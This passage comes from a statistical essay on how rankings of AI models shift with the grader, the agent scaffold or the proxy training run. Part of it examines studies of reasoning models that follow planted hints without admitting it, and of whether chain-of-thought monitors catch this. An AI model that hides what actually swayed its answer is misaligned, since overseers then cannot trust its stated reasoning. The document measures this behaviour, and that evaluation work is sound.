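|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 2 | 89.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 5 | 84.9% | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 9 | 81.0% | 3 | 6 | 36 |
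| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 3 | 75.3% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 4 | 74.8% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 6 | 73.1% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 1 | 68.3% | 7 | −6 | 36 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 8 | 62.8% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 10 | 60.9% | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 80.2% | 7 | 56.9% | 10 | −3 | 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 11 | 56.3% | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 12 | 39.7% | 12 | 0 | 0 |

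The squared differences add up to 94, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 94)/(12 × 143) = 0.67, the value Young reports. Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 are in opposite orders, so τ = (51 − 15)/66 = 0.55.

Two models account for most of the disagreement. Qwen3.5-27B falls from first place under the pipeline to seventh under Sonnet, and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Of the 15 reversed pairs, 11 include at least one of these models. Without them, four of the remaining 45 pairs are reversed, ρ rises to 0.93, and τ rises to 0.82.

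Sampling error can't explain most of the reversals. Qwen3.5-27B is 27 points ahead of OLMo-3.1-32B under the pipeline and 13 points behind it under Sonnet. If we treat the cases as independent, both gaps are larger than two standard errors in 11 of the 15 reversed pairs. In the other four, at least one gap is small enough to be due to chance. For example, R1 leads GPT-OSS-120B by only 0.1 points under the pipeline.

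Young describes the top and bottom of the ranking as stable and the middle as unstable. The bottom is stable, with QwQ-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash last under both classifiers, but the two top threes share only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The companion study goes further and calls the relative rankings stable, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

Some of the companion study's comparisons hold under both classifiers. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model is more faithful than the older one. But the order of the two OLMo models reverses. The 32-billion-parameter model is 24 points more faithful than the 7-billion-parameter one under Sonnet and 8 points less faithful under the pipeline.

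The regex detector gives two more comparisons:

| Classifiers compared | Gap in overall rate | ρ | Reversed pairs | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex and pipeline | 8.2 points | 0.99 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Pipeline and Sonnet | 12.9 points | 0.67 | 15 | 0.55 |
| Regex and Sonnet | 4.7 points | 0.63 | 17 | 0.48 |

Young remarks that the regex detector and Sonnet agree more closely with each other than either does with the pipeline. This is true of their overall rates, but their rankings of the models are the least alike of the three pairs. The regex detector and the pipeline rank the models almost identically, but this isn't independent evidence for either, since the pipeline automatically accepts every regex match. The regex figures are less certain than the others because their breakdown by hint type implies an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%, whereas the pipeline and Sonnet figures are consistent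 in both breakdowns.

### What the p-value and the interval allow us to conclude

For the rank correlation between the pipeline and Sonnet, Young reports p = 0.017 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.90. The t formula with ten degrees of freedom reproduces the p-value (t = 2.86), and Fisher's z-transformation reproduces the interval. Counting the possible rank orders directly gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the t approximation is accurate enough here.

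The p-value lets us reject only the hypothesis that the two rankings are unrelated, which was already unlikely because both classifiers were meant to detect roughly the same thing in the same transcripts.

The interval is for the correlation between the two classifiers over a larger population of reasoning models, if these 12 were a random sample from it. That correlation could plausibly be anywhere from very weak to very strong, so the data don't show whether the pipeline could generally replace Sonnet for ranking models. This uncertainty doesn't cast doubt on the large changes in rank among the 12 models themselves, because each rate is based on hundreds of transcripts.

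The two classifiers agree on 73% of individual cases, and Cohen's κ is only 0.28. Search evaluations often had a τ near 0.9 with a κ not much higher than this, because the graders' disagreements largely cancelled out over many topics. The classifiers' disagreements don't cancel out here because they affect some models much more than others.

### Each model has a different mix of hints

Part of the unevenness comes from how the study selects cases. A case enters the data only if the hint changed the model's answer, so each model has its own mix of hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a third study, uses nearly the same data. In its counts, the professor's opinion accounts for about 27% of R1's cases but only 9% of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's.

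The classifiers disagree most about the professor hint. Cases with that hint are a fifth of the data but 43% of the cases that only the pipeline classifies as faithful. Excluding them shrinks the gap between the classifiers' overall faithfulness rates from 12.9 to 5.4 percentage points. Switching from the pipeline to Sonnet will therefore tend to lower the faithfulness rate more for a model that often follows the professor hint, even if it writes about each kind of hint exactly as the other models do.

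Qwen3.5-27B probably fell mainly for this reason. Sonnet judged 96.4% of its transcripts faithful with the grader hint, but only 24.2% with the professor hint. OLMo-3.1-32B doesn't fit the explanation, since about 15% of its cases involve the professor hint and Sonnet still gives it a higher rate than the pipeline does. Averaging the five per-hint rates with equal weight would remove the effect of the mix of hints. The ranking would then show how models write about hints, regardless of which hints they follow.

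Chua and Evans give a small example of how the hint can change the order even with the same judge. Gemini's reasoning model came first, R1 second and QwQ third with three kinds of hint: the professor, a black square next to the suggested answer, and a long argument for that answer. The order reversed with a fourth kind, an answer inserted into the model's own earlier turn: Gemini's model had a rate of 0%, R1 6% and QwQ 10%. The margins of error were 5 points for R1 and 4 for QwQ, so the order of those two could easily be chance.

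### Ranking the hints instead of the models

We can also rank the five kinds of hint by how often the models admit to following them.

| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Rank | Sonnet | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 1 | 53.9% | 4 | 9 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 2 | 79.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 3 | 77.7% | 2 | 1 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 4 | 35.5% | 5 | 1 |
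| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 5 | 69.9% | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. Four of the ten pairs are reversed, so τ is also 0.2. Of the 120 possible orders of five hints, 47 have a ρ of at least 0.2 with the pipeline's order. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 94/120, or 0.78, for ρ, and 0.82 for τ.

Fisher's method gives an interval from about −0.83 to 0.92, which covers most of the possible range. The ρ of 0.2 also depends heavily on which hints are included. Without sycophancy, it rises to 0.8, because only consistency and metadata still swap ranks. Without consistency, it falls to −0.2. With a different fifth hint, the result could have looked like strong agreement or mild disagreement.

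The 10,276 cases don't raise n above five, but they do establish that the order of these particular hints changed. Sycophancy is 9 points above the unethical hint with the pipeline and 25 points below it with Sonnet, and each figure is based on thousands of cases. So the p-value can be high even when a reversal is beyond doubt.

The reversal affects one of the companion study's main conclusions. Using Sonnet's rates, Young concludes that models least often admit to being influenced by social pressure (the sycophancy and consistency hints), and suggests that admitting deference may conflict with their training. By the pipeline's rates, sycophancy is the hint they admit to most often. Young's explanation may still be right, but it depends on Sonnet's definition of an admission.

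### Mention or dependence

Young argues that the classifiers disagree because they measure different things. The regex detector checks whether the text mentions the hint at all, while Sonnet checks whether the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer. In a typical disputed transcript, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The pipeline counts this transcript as faithful because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because it presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

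The counts for the sycophancy hint fit this explanation very well. In 883 cases the pipeline called the transcript faithful and Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened in only two. We would expect this imbalance if dependence were simply a stricter version of mention.

The explanation works less well for metadata, where the pipeline alone accepted 151 cases and Sonnet alone accepted 297. The regex patterns seem to have missed indirect references. In Young's example, the model writes that an answer fits the "expected format", and Sonnet counts this as a reference to the planted answer key. That is a generous reading of a vague phrase, so Sonnet isn't always the stricter classifier.

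The pipeline also mixes two tests, one for mention of the hint and one for dependence on it. According to the companion study, the pipeline's three language models received the same question as Sonnet, whether the hint was "load-bearing". They saw only transcripts that matched no pattern, cut to 4,000 characters. A transcript that names the professor passes automatically, while one that paraphrases the hint has to show that the answer depended on it. This favours models whose usual phrasing matches the patterns, which may be one reason OLMo-3.1-32B does better under Sonnet.

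If the question is whether the chain of thought states that the hint swayed the answer, dependence seems the better definition. The model switched to the hinted answer in every case in the data, so a transcript that cites only independent analysis probably omits part of the reason for the switch, though models also change answers for other reasons. Chua and Evans found that randomness and small changes in the prompt caused switches 1 to 5% of the time, compared with roughly 10 to 30% for the hints. For a monitor that only needs to alert a person to a suspicious influence, a mention of the hint may be enough.

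### No human labels

Young had no human labels to check the classifiers against, and used their agreement with each other instead. Disagreement can show that at least one classifier is wrong by a given definition, but not which one. High agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy if the classifiers made the same mistakes.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, labelled 100 transcripts by hand and compared their labels with those of a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. People found an admission in 16 transcripts. The model found only five of these, and it reported nine others that people rejected. It agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, while a judge that never found an admission would have agreed 84% of the time. GPT-4o did better, with 87% agreement and only one false alarm, but it missed 12 of the 16.

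By contrast, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a κ of 0.94 between its judge and a person who labelled 100 items without seeing the judge's verdicts. The labels were "silent" and "verbalized", a distinction that is closer to mention than to dependence and probably easier to judge consistently.

A similar check on Young's data would need to cover each model and each hint, because errors spread evenly across models would leave the ranking mostly unchanged. A few hundred labels, mostly for Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, would show which ranking people agree with. The labellers would first have to agree on a definition. Otherwise, some might look for a mention of the hint and others for dependence on it, as the classifiers did.

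### Which text, and which kind of test

The choice of text can matter more than the choice of classifier. Reasoning models produce a long thinking text and then a short visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched both texts for keywords related to the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the keywords appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer.

Ranking the 12 models by this share, from lowest to highest, gives a ρ of −0.59 with Sonnet's ranking. The models whose reasoning Sonnet judged most faithful tend to be those that leave the hint out of their visible answers. Part of this is automatic, because a model that never mentions the hint in its thinking has nothing to leave out later. Some answers are also just a single letter, so they can't mention the hint. Still, a faithfulness ranking based on the thinking text would badly mislead a company that shows users only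 the answers.

The keywords change the order of the hints again. Sycophancy is the most openly acknowledged, with keywords in both texts in 58.8% of its cases. Young warns that the contrast with Sonnet's ranking may come from the measurement method rather than the models.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the whole approach, arguing that a chain of thought is a compressed report, so leaving out the hint may make it incomplete without making it unfaithful. They took transcripts with no acknowledgement of the hint, replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the reasoning had contributed to the answer and counted as faithful by this test.

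I also use their results to compare two rankings of five models on a set of science questions with the professor hint. One ranks the models by how often they admit to the hint, and the other by how often the answer changes in this test.

The two rankings have a ρ of 0. Qwen-3-32B comes first in both, but Llama-3.3-70B is second in admissions and last in the test with the dots. Five models are again too few to support a firm conclusion, and the second ranking covers only the transcripts without an admission.

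Other comparisons suggest that agreement depends on how similar the definitions are. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), two versions of the same measure, the change in an answer's probability and in its log probability, rank individual outputs almost identically (ρ = 0.92 to 1.00). *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a measure based on intervening in the model with three based on correlation, and finds an average ρ of only about 0 to 0.2.

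### Later comparisons of models

When papers cite a faithfulness rate, they can easily leave out which classifier produced it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a range of 39.7% to 89.9% for Young's 12 models in a sentence that doesn't name the classifier, Sonnet. Under the pipeline, the range would be 37.1% to 98.9%, and a different model would rank first.

A ranking of models by faithfulness also differs from a ranking by how easily hints sway them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) found no significant correlation between the two across 11 models.

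Young recommends applying at least two classifiers to the same transcripts and reporting the range. This is affordable, since Sonnet's judgments on all 10,276 cases cost $49. The range should include the rankings as well as the rates, because 69.7% and 82.6% don't show that the top model fell to seventh place.

Developers have begun to compare models by monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash using the same monitor, and matches them by output length because longer outputs are often easier to monitor. These controls make the comparison fairer, but the monitor could still suit one model's writing better than the other's. Repeating the comparison with a second monitor would test whether the ranking depends on the choice of monitor.

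## Same models, different agent software

A model working as an agent can act only through its scaffold, so its score reflects both the model and the scaffold. The scaffold also controls how much the model sees of its own earlier work and when it can retry.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, used the published results of 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to measure how much the agent software, or scaffold, matters. With nine different scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 programming problems, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries overall span only 8.8 points. The entries come from different teams and dates, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Even three entries that combine Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same company's scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

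A new scaffold changes the order of the models only if it affects them unevenly. In the 15-task test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, switching from direct tool calls to a scaffold called ReAct led to a nearly uniform drop. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 each completed three fewer tasks, and GPT-4o completed four fewer. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found an uneven effect on Online Mind2Web, a test of using live websites. Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A study that used only one of these two scaffolds would favour one company's models.

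Readers can easily mistake a nearly equal shift in all models' scores for an interaction between model and agent software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a search tool that added 2.1 to 2.2 points to each model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark. A gain this even could reverse two models' order only if they were almost tied, or if only one had the tool, yet the paper cites a resulting reversal between MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as a visible interaction.

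### Splitting the variance

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to run many models on many benchmarks with the same software. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy and colleagues used its data to estimate how much the model ranking depends on the scaffold. The data cover 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models with 13 scaffolds. A model run at two reasoning-effort levels counts as two. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, typically a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark.

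Hardy and colleagues use a method from generalizability theory. For each benchmark, they write the log-odds that a model solves a task as an average plus adjustments for the difficulty of the task, the strength of the model, the quality of the scaffold and each pairing of the three. The model–scaffold adjustment, for example, is how much better or worse a model does with a scaffold than the general quality of the two would predict. They then estimate how widely each kind of adjustment varies. The residual is whatever remains, including chance variation in a single run.

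For GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and other tools, they estimate these shares of the variance:

| Source | Share | Effect on the order of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 28.0% | none |
| Residual | 26.7% | shrinks with more tasks or scaffolds |
| Scaffold | 19.4% | none |
| Task–model | 10.2% | shrinks with more tasks |
| Model–scaffold | 7.9% | shrinks with more scaffolds |
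| Model | 4.2% | the difference to be measured |
| Task–scaffold | 3.6% | none |

Three of the sources have no effect because they raise or lower every model equally, provided that all the models face the same tasks with the same scaffolds. The other four determine the reliability of a model ranking:

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_TM/t + V_MS/s + V_R/(ts))

V_M is the variance between models, V_TM the task–model variance, V_MS the model–scaffold variance and V_R the residual variance. t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. Reliability is 1 if the differences between models would stay the same with new tasks and scaffolds, and 0 if none of them would persist.

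### Why more tasks barely help

With one scaffold and the 165 GAIA tasks in these data, the shares in the table give a reliability of 4.2/(4.2 + 0.06 + 7.9 + 0.16), or 0.34. Averaging over the tasks reduces the task–model variance to 0.06 and the residual to 0.16, but the model–scaffold variance stays at 7.9 because each model runs with the same scaffold on every task.

As t grows without limit, the formula becomes

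reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MS/s)

For GAIA with one scaffold, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability by only 0.01, to 4.2/12.1, or 0.35. Adding a second scaffold instead would raise it to 0.51, and reaching 0.80 would take about eight scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues report these reliabilities for the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fixed model–scaffold pairs | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
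|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

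These are medians of the estimates, so the GAIA values differ slightly from the worked example. The model reliabilities match the published variance shares only if s = 1, so they describe a ranking made with a single scaffold. Averaging over each benchmark's two or three scaffolds would give higher reliabilities.

The largest gain from unlimited tasks is 0.097, on TAU-bench Airline, a test of customer service. With only 50 tasks, the task–model variance and the residual make up about 30% of the error on this benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one of the benchmark's scaffolds after discovering that the scaffold's prompt contained examples from the test, but Hardy and colleagues still list it among the three they analysed.

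Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks helps more for ranking models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for all nine. They estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would reach 0.71 for about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These projections depend heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research. It separates the models best, and removing it lowered the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark did.

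### Why fixed pairs rank so reliably

A company choosing a finished product doesn't need to separate the model from the scaffold. For this purpose, differences between scaffolds are part of what the test should measure, so the reliability of fixed pairs counts them as real differences:

reliability of pairs = (V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_TM + V_TS + V_R)/t)

V_S is the variance between scaffolds, and V_TS is the task–scaffold variance. For GAIA the result is 0.99. More than half of the numerator comes from V_S, so the ranking of pairs is largely a ranking of scaffolds. Scaffolds built for a benchmark often beat the general-purpose one. On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialist scaffold won nine of the 12 comparisons in which both scaffolds ran the same model.

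The high values also depend on the wide range of systems. Liu and colleagues calculated KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for tests marked right or wrong, for the entries on SWE-bench Verified. It was 0.994 for all 134 entries, 0.722 for the top 20 and 0.475 for the top ten. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 problems and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 can separate them. Among the top thirty, no entry differed significantly from the next one down (the smallest p-value was 0.545).

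*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks can still rank agents accurately when the scaffold changes. Ndzomga selected each subset using agents with some scaffolds, then tested it on agents with a different scaffold. With the best selection method, the subset ranked the new agents much as the full benchmark did (τ = 0.80), although it predicted their scores less well. The two rankings share some of their random error because the subset is part of the full benchmark. They also cover the same model–scaffold pairs, so the study doesn't test whether two scaffolds put the models in the same order, and its result can be consistent with the low reliabilities for models.

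### Agreement between scaffolds

To answer that question, Hardy and colleagues calculate the agreement to expect between two scaffolds drawn at random and tested on the same tasks:

agreement = (V_M + V_TM/t) / (V_M + V_TM/t + V_MS + V_R/t)

The correlation between scaffolds, measured on the log-odds scale, ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The intervals don't overlap, so these two benchmarks probably differ. By the usual conversion for normally distributed scores, two scaffolds would order about 55% of model pairs the same way at 0.151, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, and about 82% at 0.852.

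These results are nearly the same finding as the model reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841. With s = 1, the two formulas have the same denominator, and the only difference is that the numerator here also includes the small term V_TM/t. It is included because both scaffolds are tested on the same tasks, so a model that happens to suit those tasks scores higher under both.

Scaffolds can also change which tasks get solved without changing the overall score much. On Online Mind2Web, the task–scaffold variance is about seven times the task–model variance, so which tasks an agent solves depends more on its scaffold than on its model.

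### Four outside benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues also fitted all nine benchmarks together to produce an adjusted ranking, meant to remove the effects of the benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds used to test each model. They compared this ranking and a ranking by plain average score against four outside benchmarks. When an outside benchmark overlapped with one of the nine, they left that benchmark out of the nine when fitting.

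| Outside benchmark | Shared models | τ with average score (95% interval) | τ with adjusted ranking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 (−0.52 to 0.85) | 0.87 (0.38 to 0.98) |
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 0.84) | 0.71 (0.15 to 0.93) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 (−0.17 to 0.87) | 0.81 (0.36 to 0.95) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 (0.31 to 0.75) | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.87) |

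(The τ in τ²-bench, a customer-service test, is only part of its name.)

The intervals show that six or seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. With six models, the interval for the average score's correlation with τ²-bench runs from clearly negative to very high. With 20 models, the whole interval is clearly positive. The intervals match Fisher's method with a standard error of √(0.437/(n − 4)), a common choice for Kendall's τ, which is 0.47 for six models and 0.17 for 20.

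The adjusted ranking agrees better than the average score with all four benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that it is the better ranking. The six models on τ²-bench form 15 pairs. The average score orders 10 of these pairs the same way as τ²-bench, and the adjusted ranking orders 14 the same way, so the large difference in τ comes from four pairs. On each of the two benchmarks with seven models, the difference is three pairs.

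Hardy and colleagues resampled the models to test the difference directly, and all four intervals included zero. For SWE-bench Verified, the adjusted ranking's advantage was 0.22, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.50. All four results favour the adjusted ranking, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 even if they were independent, and they aren't, because they share the same adjusted ranking and some of the same models. The adjusted ranking also does better in a combined analysis of 52 observations, 0.63 to 0.43, but that analysis counts many models more than once and gives no interval for the difference.

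The average score is also a weak baseline. Only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark, so a model can have a higher average just because it ran on easier ones. Ranking the models within each benchmark and then averaging the ranks would remove much of that advantage without adjusting for scaffolds. Comparing the scaffold-adjusted ranking with this simpler one would better test whether the adjustment adds anything.

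### Stricter tests for the same agents

A reliability near 1 for fixed pairs covers only the sources of variation in the formula, which don't include the grader, for example. SWE-bench Verified grades an agent's patch (its change to the code) by running the software project's own tests, which can miss errors. In one problem, a database password had to be converted to text, but the original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 faulty patches passed.

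*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write stricter tests. The model first wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran. Then it wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 patches from the top thirty agents, although all the patches had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

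Yu and colleagues report a Spearman's ρ of 0.82 between the old and new rankings in their main results and 0.79 in an appendix. Calculating ρ from the ranks they list gives 0.83. Of the 435 pairs of entries, 77 are reversed, so Kendall's τ is 0.65. An agent from the software company Sonar rose from eighth to second, while an entry from TRAE, a coding agent, fell from seventh to 18th.

Chance could explain more than half of the variance in how much the agents' scores drop, although probably not all of it. The drops range from 10.6 to 18.4 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0. If every patch had the same 19.8% chance of failing, the standard deviation would still be about 1.5 points. The agents' original scores span only 8.4 points, so small differences in the drop are enough to reorder them.

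The new tests might also reject correct patches that differ from the official solution. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 problems by hand and found 53 where passing the tests required details specific to that solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the final results. Excluding the 53 problems instead gives a ρ of 0.86.

The order held much better among 29 models that all used the same simple scaffold, where the listed ranks give a ρ of 0.99. This is mostly because their original scores ranged widely, from 8% to 74%. But the ten best span only 9.6 points, and their ρ is still 0.98. Their scores also dropped by more similar amounts, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Part of the reordering among the top thirty may therefore come from scaffolds that differ in how often they fail to catch a faulty patch, though ten models are too few to be sure.

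### A variance model or a plain rank correlation

A plain rank correlation between two scaffolds requires only each model's score with both, and no assumptions about how the scores arise. The two rankings also show exactly which models changed places. But a low Kendall's τ could mean either that the scaffolds suit different models or that the test had too few tasks to rank the models reliably.

The variance model separates these causes, so it can predict whether more tasks or more scaffolds would help. It can also use models that ran with only one scaffold, which a rank correlation must leave out. But it requires the result of every attempt at every task, and enough models that ran with several scaffolds.

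The USACO benchmark of programming contests lacks that overlap. Its 13 models ran in 14 combinations with two scaffolds, so only one model ran with both, and a rank correlation can't be calculated. The variance model still gives a reliability of 0.375, but data from one AI model aren't enough to estimate how much the differences between models depend on the scaffold. The estimate must therefore rest mainly on the prior, the analysts' starting assumption about how large each variance is likely to be. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty for USACO is very large.

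The statistical model also treats the scaffolds as a random sample from a larger population, although developers often build a scaffold for a particular benchmark. With only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, it is hard to say what that population would be. The statistical model also assumes that each model–scaffold adjustment is independent of the others. This appears not to hold for Online Mind2Web, where Claude models as a group did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's with the other. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

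A rank correlation can be a useful check on the variance model when enough models ran with both scaffolds, as ten did on Online Mind2Web. Kendall's τ over those ten would test the estimated agreement of 0.151 without the variance model's assumptions, and comparing the two rankings would show whether most of the pairs that change order contain one Claude model and one OpenAI model.

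## Ranking datasets instead of models: small and large training runs, and test difficulty

A developer planning a large language model has to choose a corpus, the text the model will learn from, but can't afford to train the full-size model on every candidate. The usual shortcut is to train a small model on each corpus and pick the corpus whose small model does best. This works as long as the corpora keep the same order as the model grows, even though the small models' absolute scores are a poor guide to the large model's and may be close to zero for every corpus on hard benchmarks. In a rank correlation between the small and large runs, n is the number of corpora.

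### DataDecide

A developer who trains one large model on the chosen corpus never learns whether another corpus would have been better. To allow that comparison, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 corpora, including well-known collections of web text such as C4 and variants that they made by filtering, mixing or removing duplicates. For each corpus, they used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. They trained the largest models on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words).

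Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora by the average accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and used this ranking as the target. They then measured decision accuracy, the share of corpus pairs whose order is the same with small models as with the large ones. It was about 80% for models with 150 million parameters.

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so the small models got about 240 right and 60 wrong. Decision accuracy is the same measure as the pairwise accuracy used for translation metrics, so without ties it converts to Kendall's τ in the same way:

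decision accuracy = (1 + τ)/2

0.80 = (1 + 0.6)/2, so τ = 0.6

For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.8.

Each of these small runs used about 2% of the compute of a large one, by the usual estimate. Small runs for all 25 corpora therefore used about half the compute of a single large run, so 80% accuracy is a good result for the compute spent. Some of the 60 errors probably involve near-ties that no small experiment could settle, since scores from repeated large runs on the same corpus could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most benchmarks.

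Other errors come from crossovers, where one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. A ranking at a single size can't predict a crossover. A scaling law could in principle, because it fits a curve to each corpus's results at several sizes and extends it to the target size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none predicted the better corpus more accurately than single-size rankings did with the same compute. The best versions missed the large models' accuracy by about 3 points on average, which is a small error for a forecast but too large to rank corpora that differ by a point or two.

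How well small models predicted the ranking of the corpora depended heavily on the benchmark. The science test ARC Easy gave a usable order with very small models, while BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was barely better than guessing until the models were nearly full size. On many benchmarks, small models predicted the ranking better when Magnusson and colleagues scored the corpora by the probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of by how often it chose that answer. This probability can rise long before the model's choice changes. With this measure, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU and two programming benchmarks, among others, with 0.01% of the target compute. Close to the target size, ordinary accuracy predicted the ranking better.

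In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran small models on expert solutions to problems and recorded measures for each token, such as the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's token was among its top predictions. Their best measure ranked the same 25 corpora as well as direct testing did, with roughly 10,000 times less compute. However, the best of the 80 measures they built could have done well partly by chance, since they compared only 25 corpora. A developer should therefore choose a measure before seeing the target ranking.

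### Signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues used the DataDecide models to ask why some benchmarks preserve the order of corpora better than others. They define the two quantities as follows:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / their mean

The signal covers a set of models trained with similar compute, here one per corpus. The noise uses scores from the end of training, when a model's ability hardly changes. Training the same model several times with different random seeds would measure noise more directly, but it takes far more compute. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters to compare the methods, and found that the end-of-training measure closely tracked the measures based on repeated training across benchmarks (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

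The correlation of 0.79 given earlier between signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy is slightly inflated, because Heineman and colleagues tried about 20 measures of spread and kept the one that best predicted decision accuracy. Many of the other measures gave similar results, though.

They then tested three ways to raise the ratio. One was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. MMLU has 57 subjects, and using only the 16 with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. They suggest that a low ratio may also indicate faulty questions, because ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since we would expect an overlap of about seven by chance.

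Another was to average each model's last few scores. For models with 60 million parameters, this raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most single benchmarks, it changed decision accuracy by less than a point.

The largest gains came from replacing the usual score with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length. The table shows the ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and how often results from 150-million-parameter models ordered a pair of corpora correctly.

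| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
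| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

On Minerva MATH, τ rose from 0.02 to 0.80. The ratio is only a rough guide, because HellaSwag's decision accuracy rose by 21 points with hardly any change in its ratio, and PIQA's ratio doubled without any benefit.

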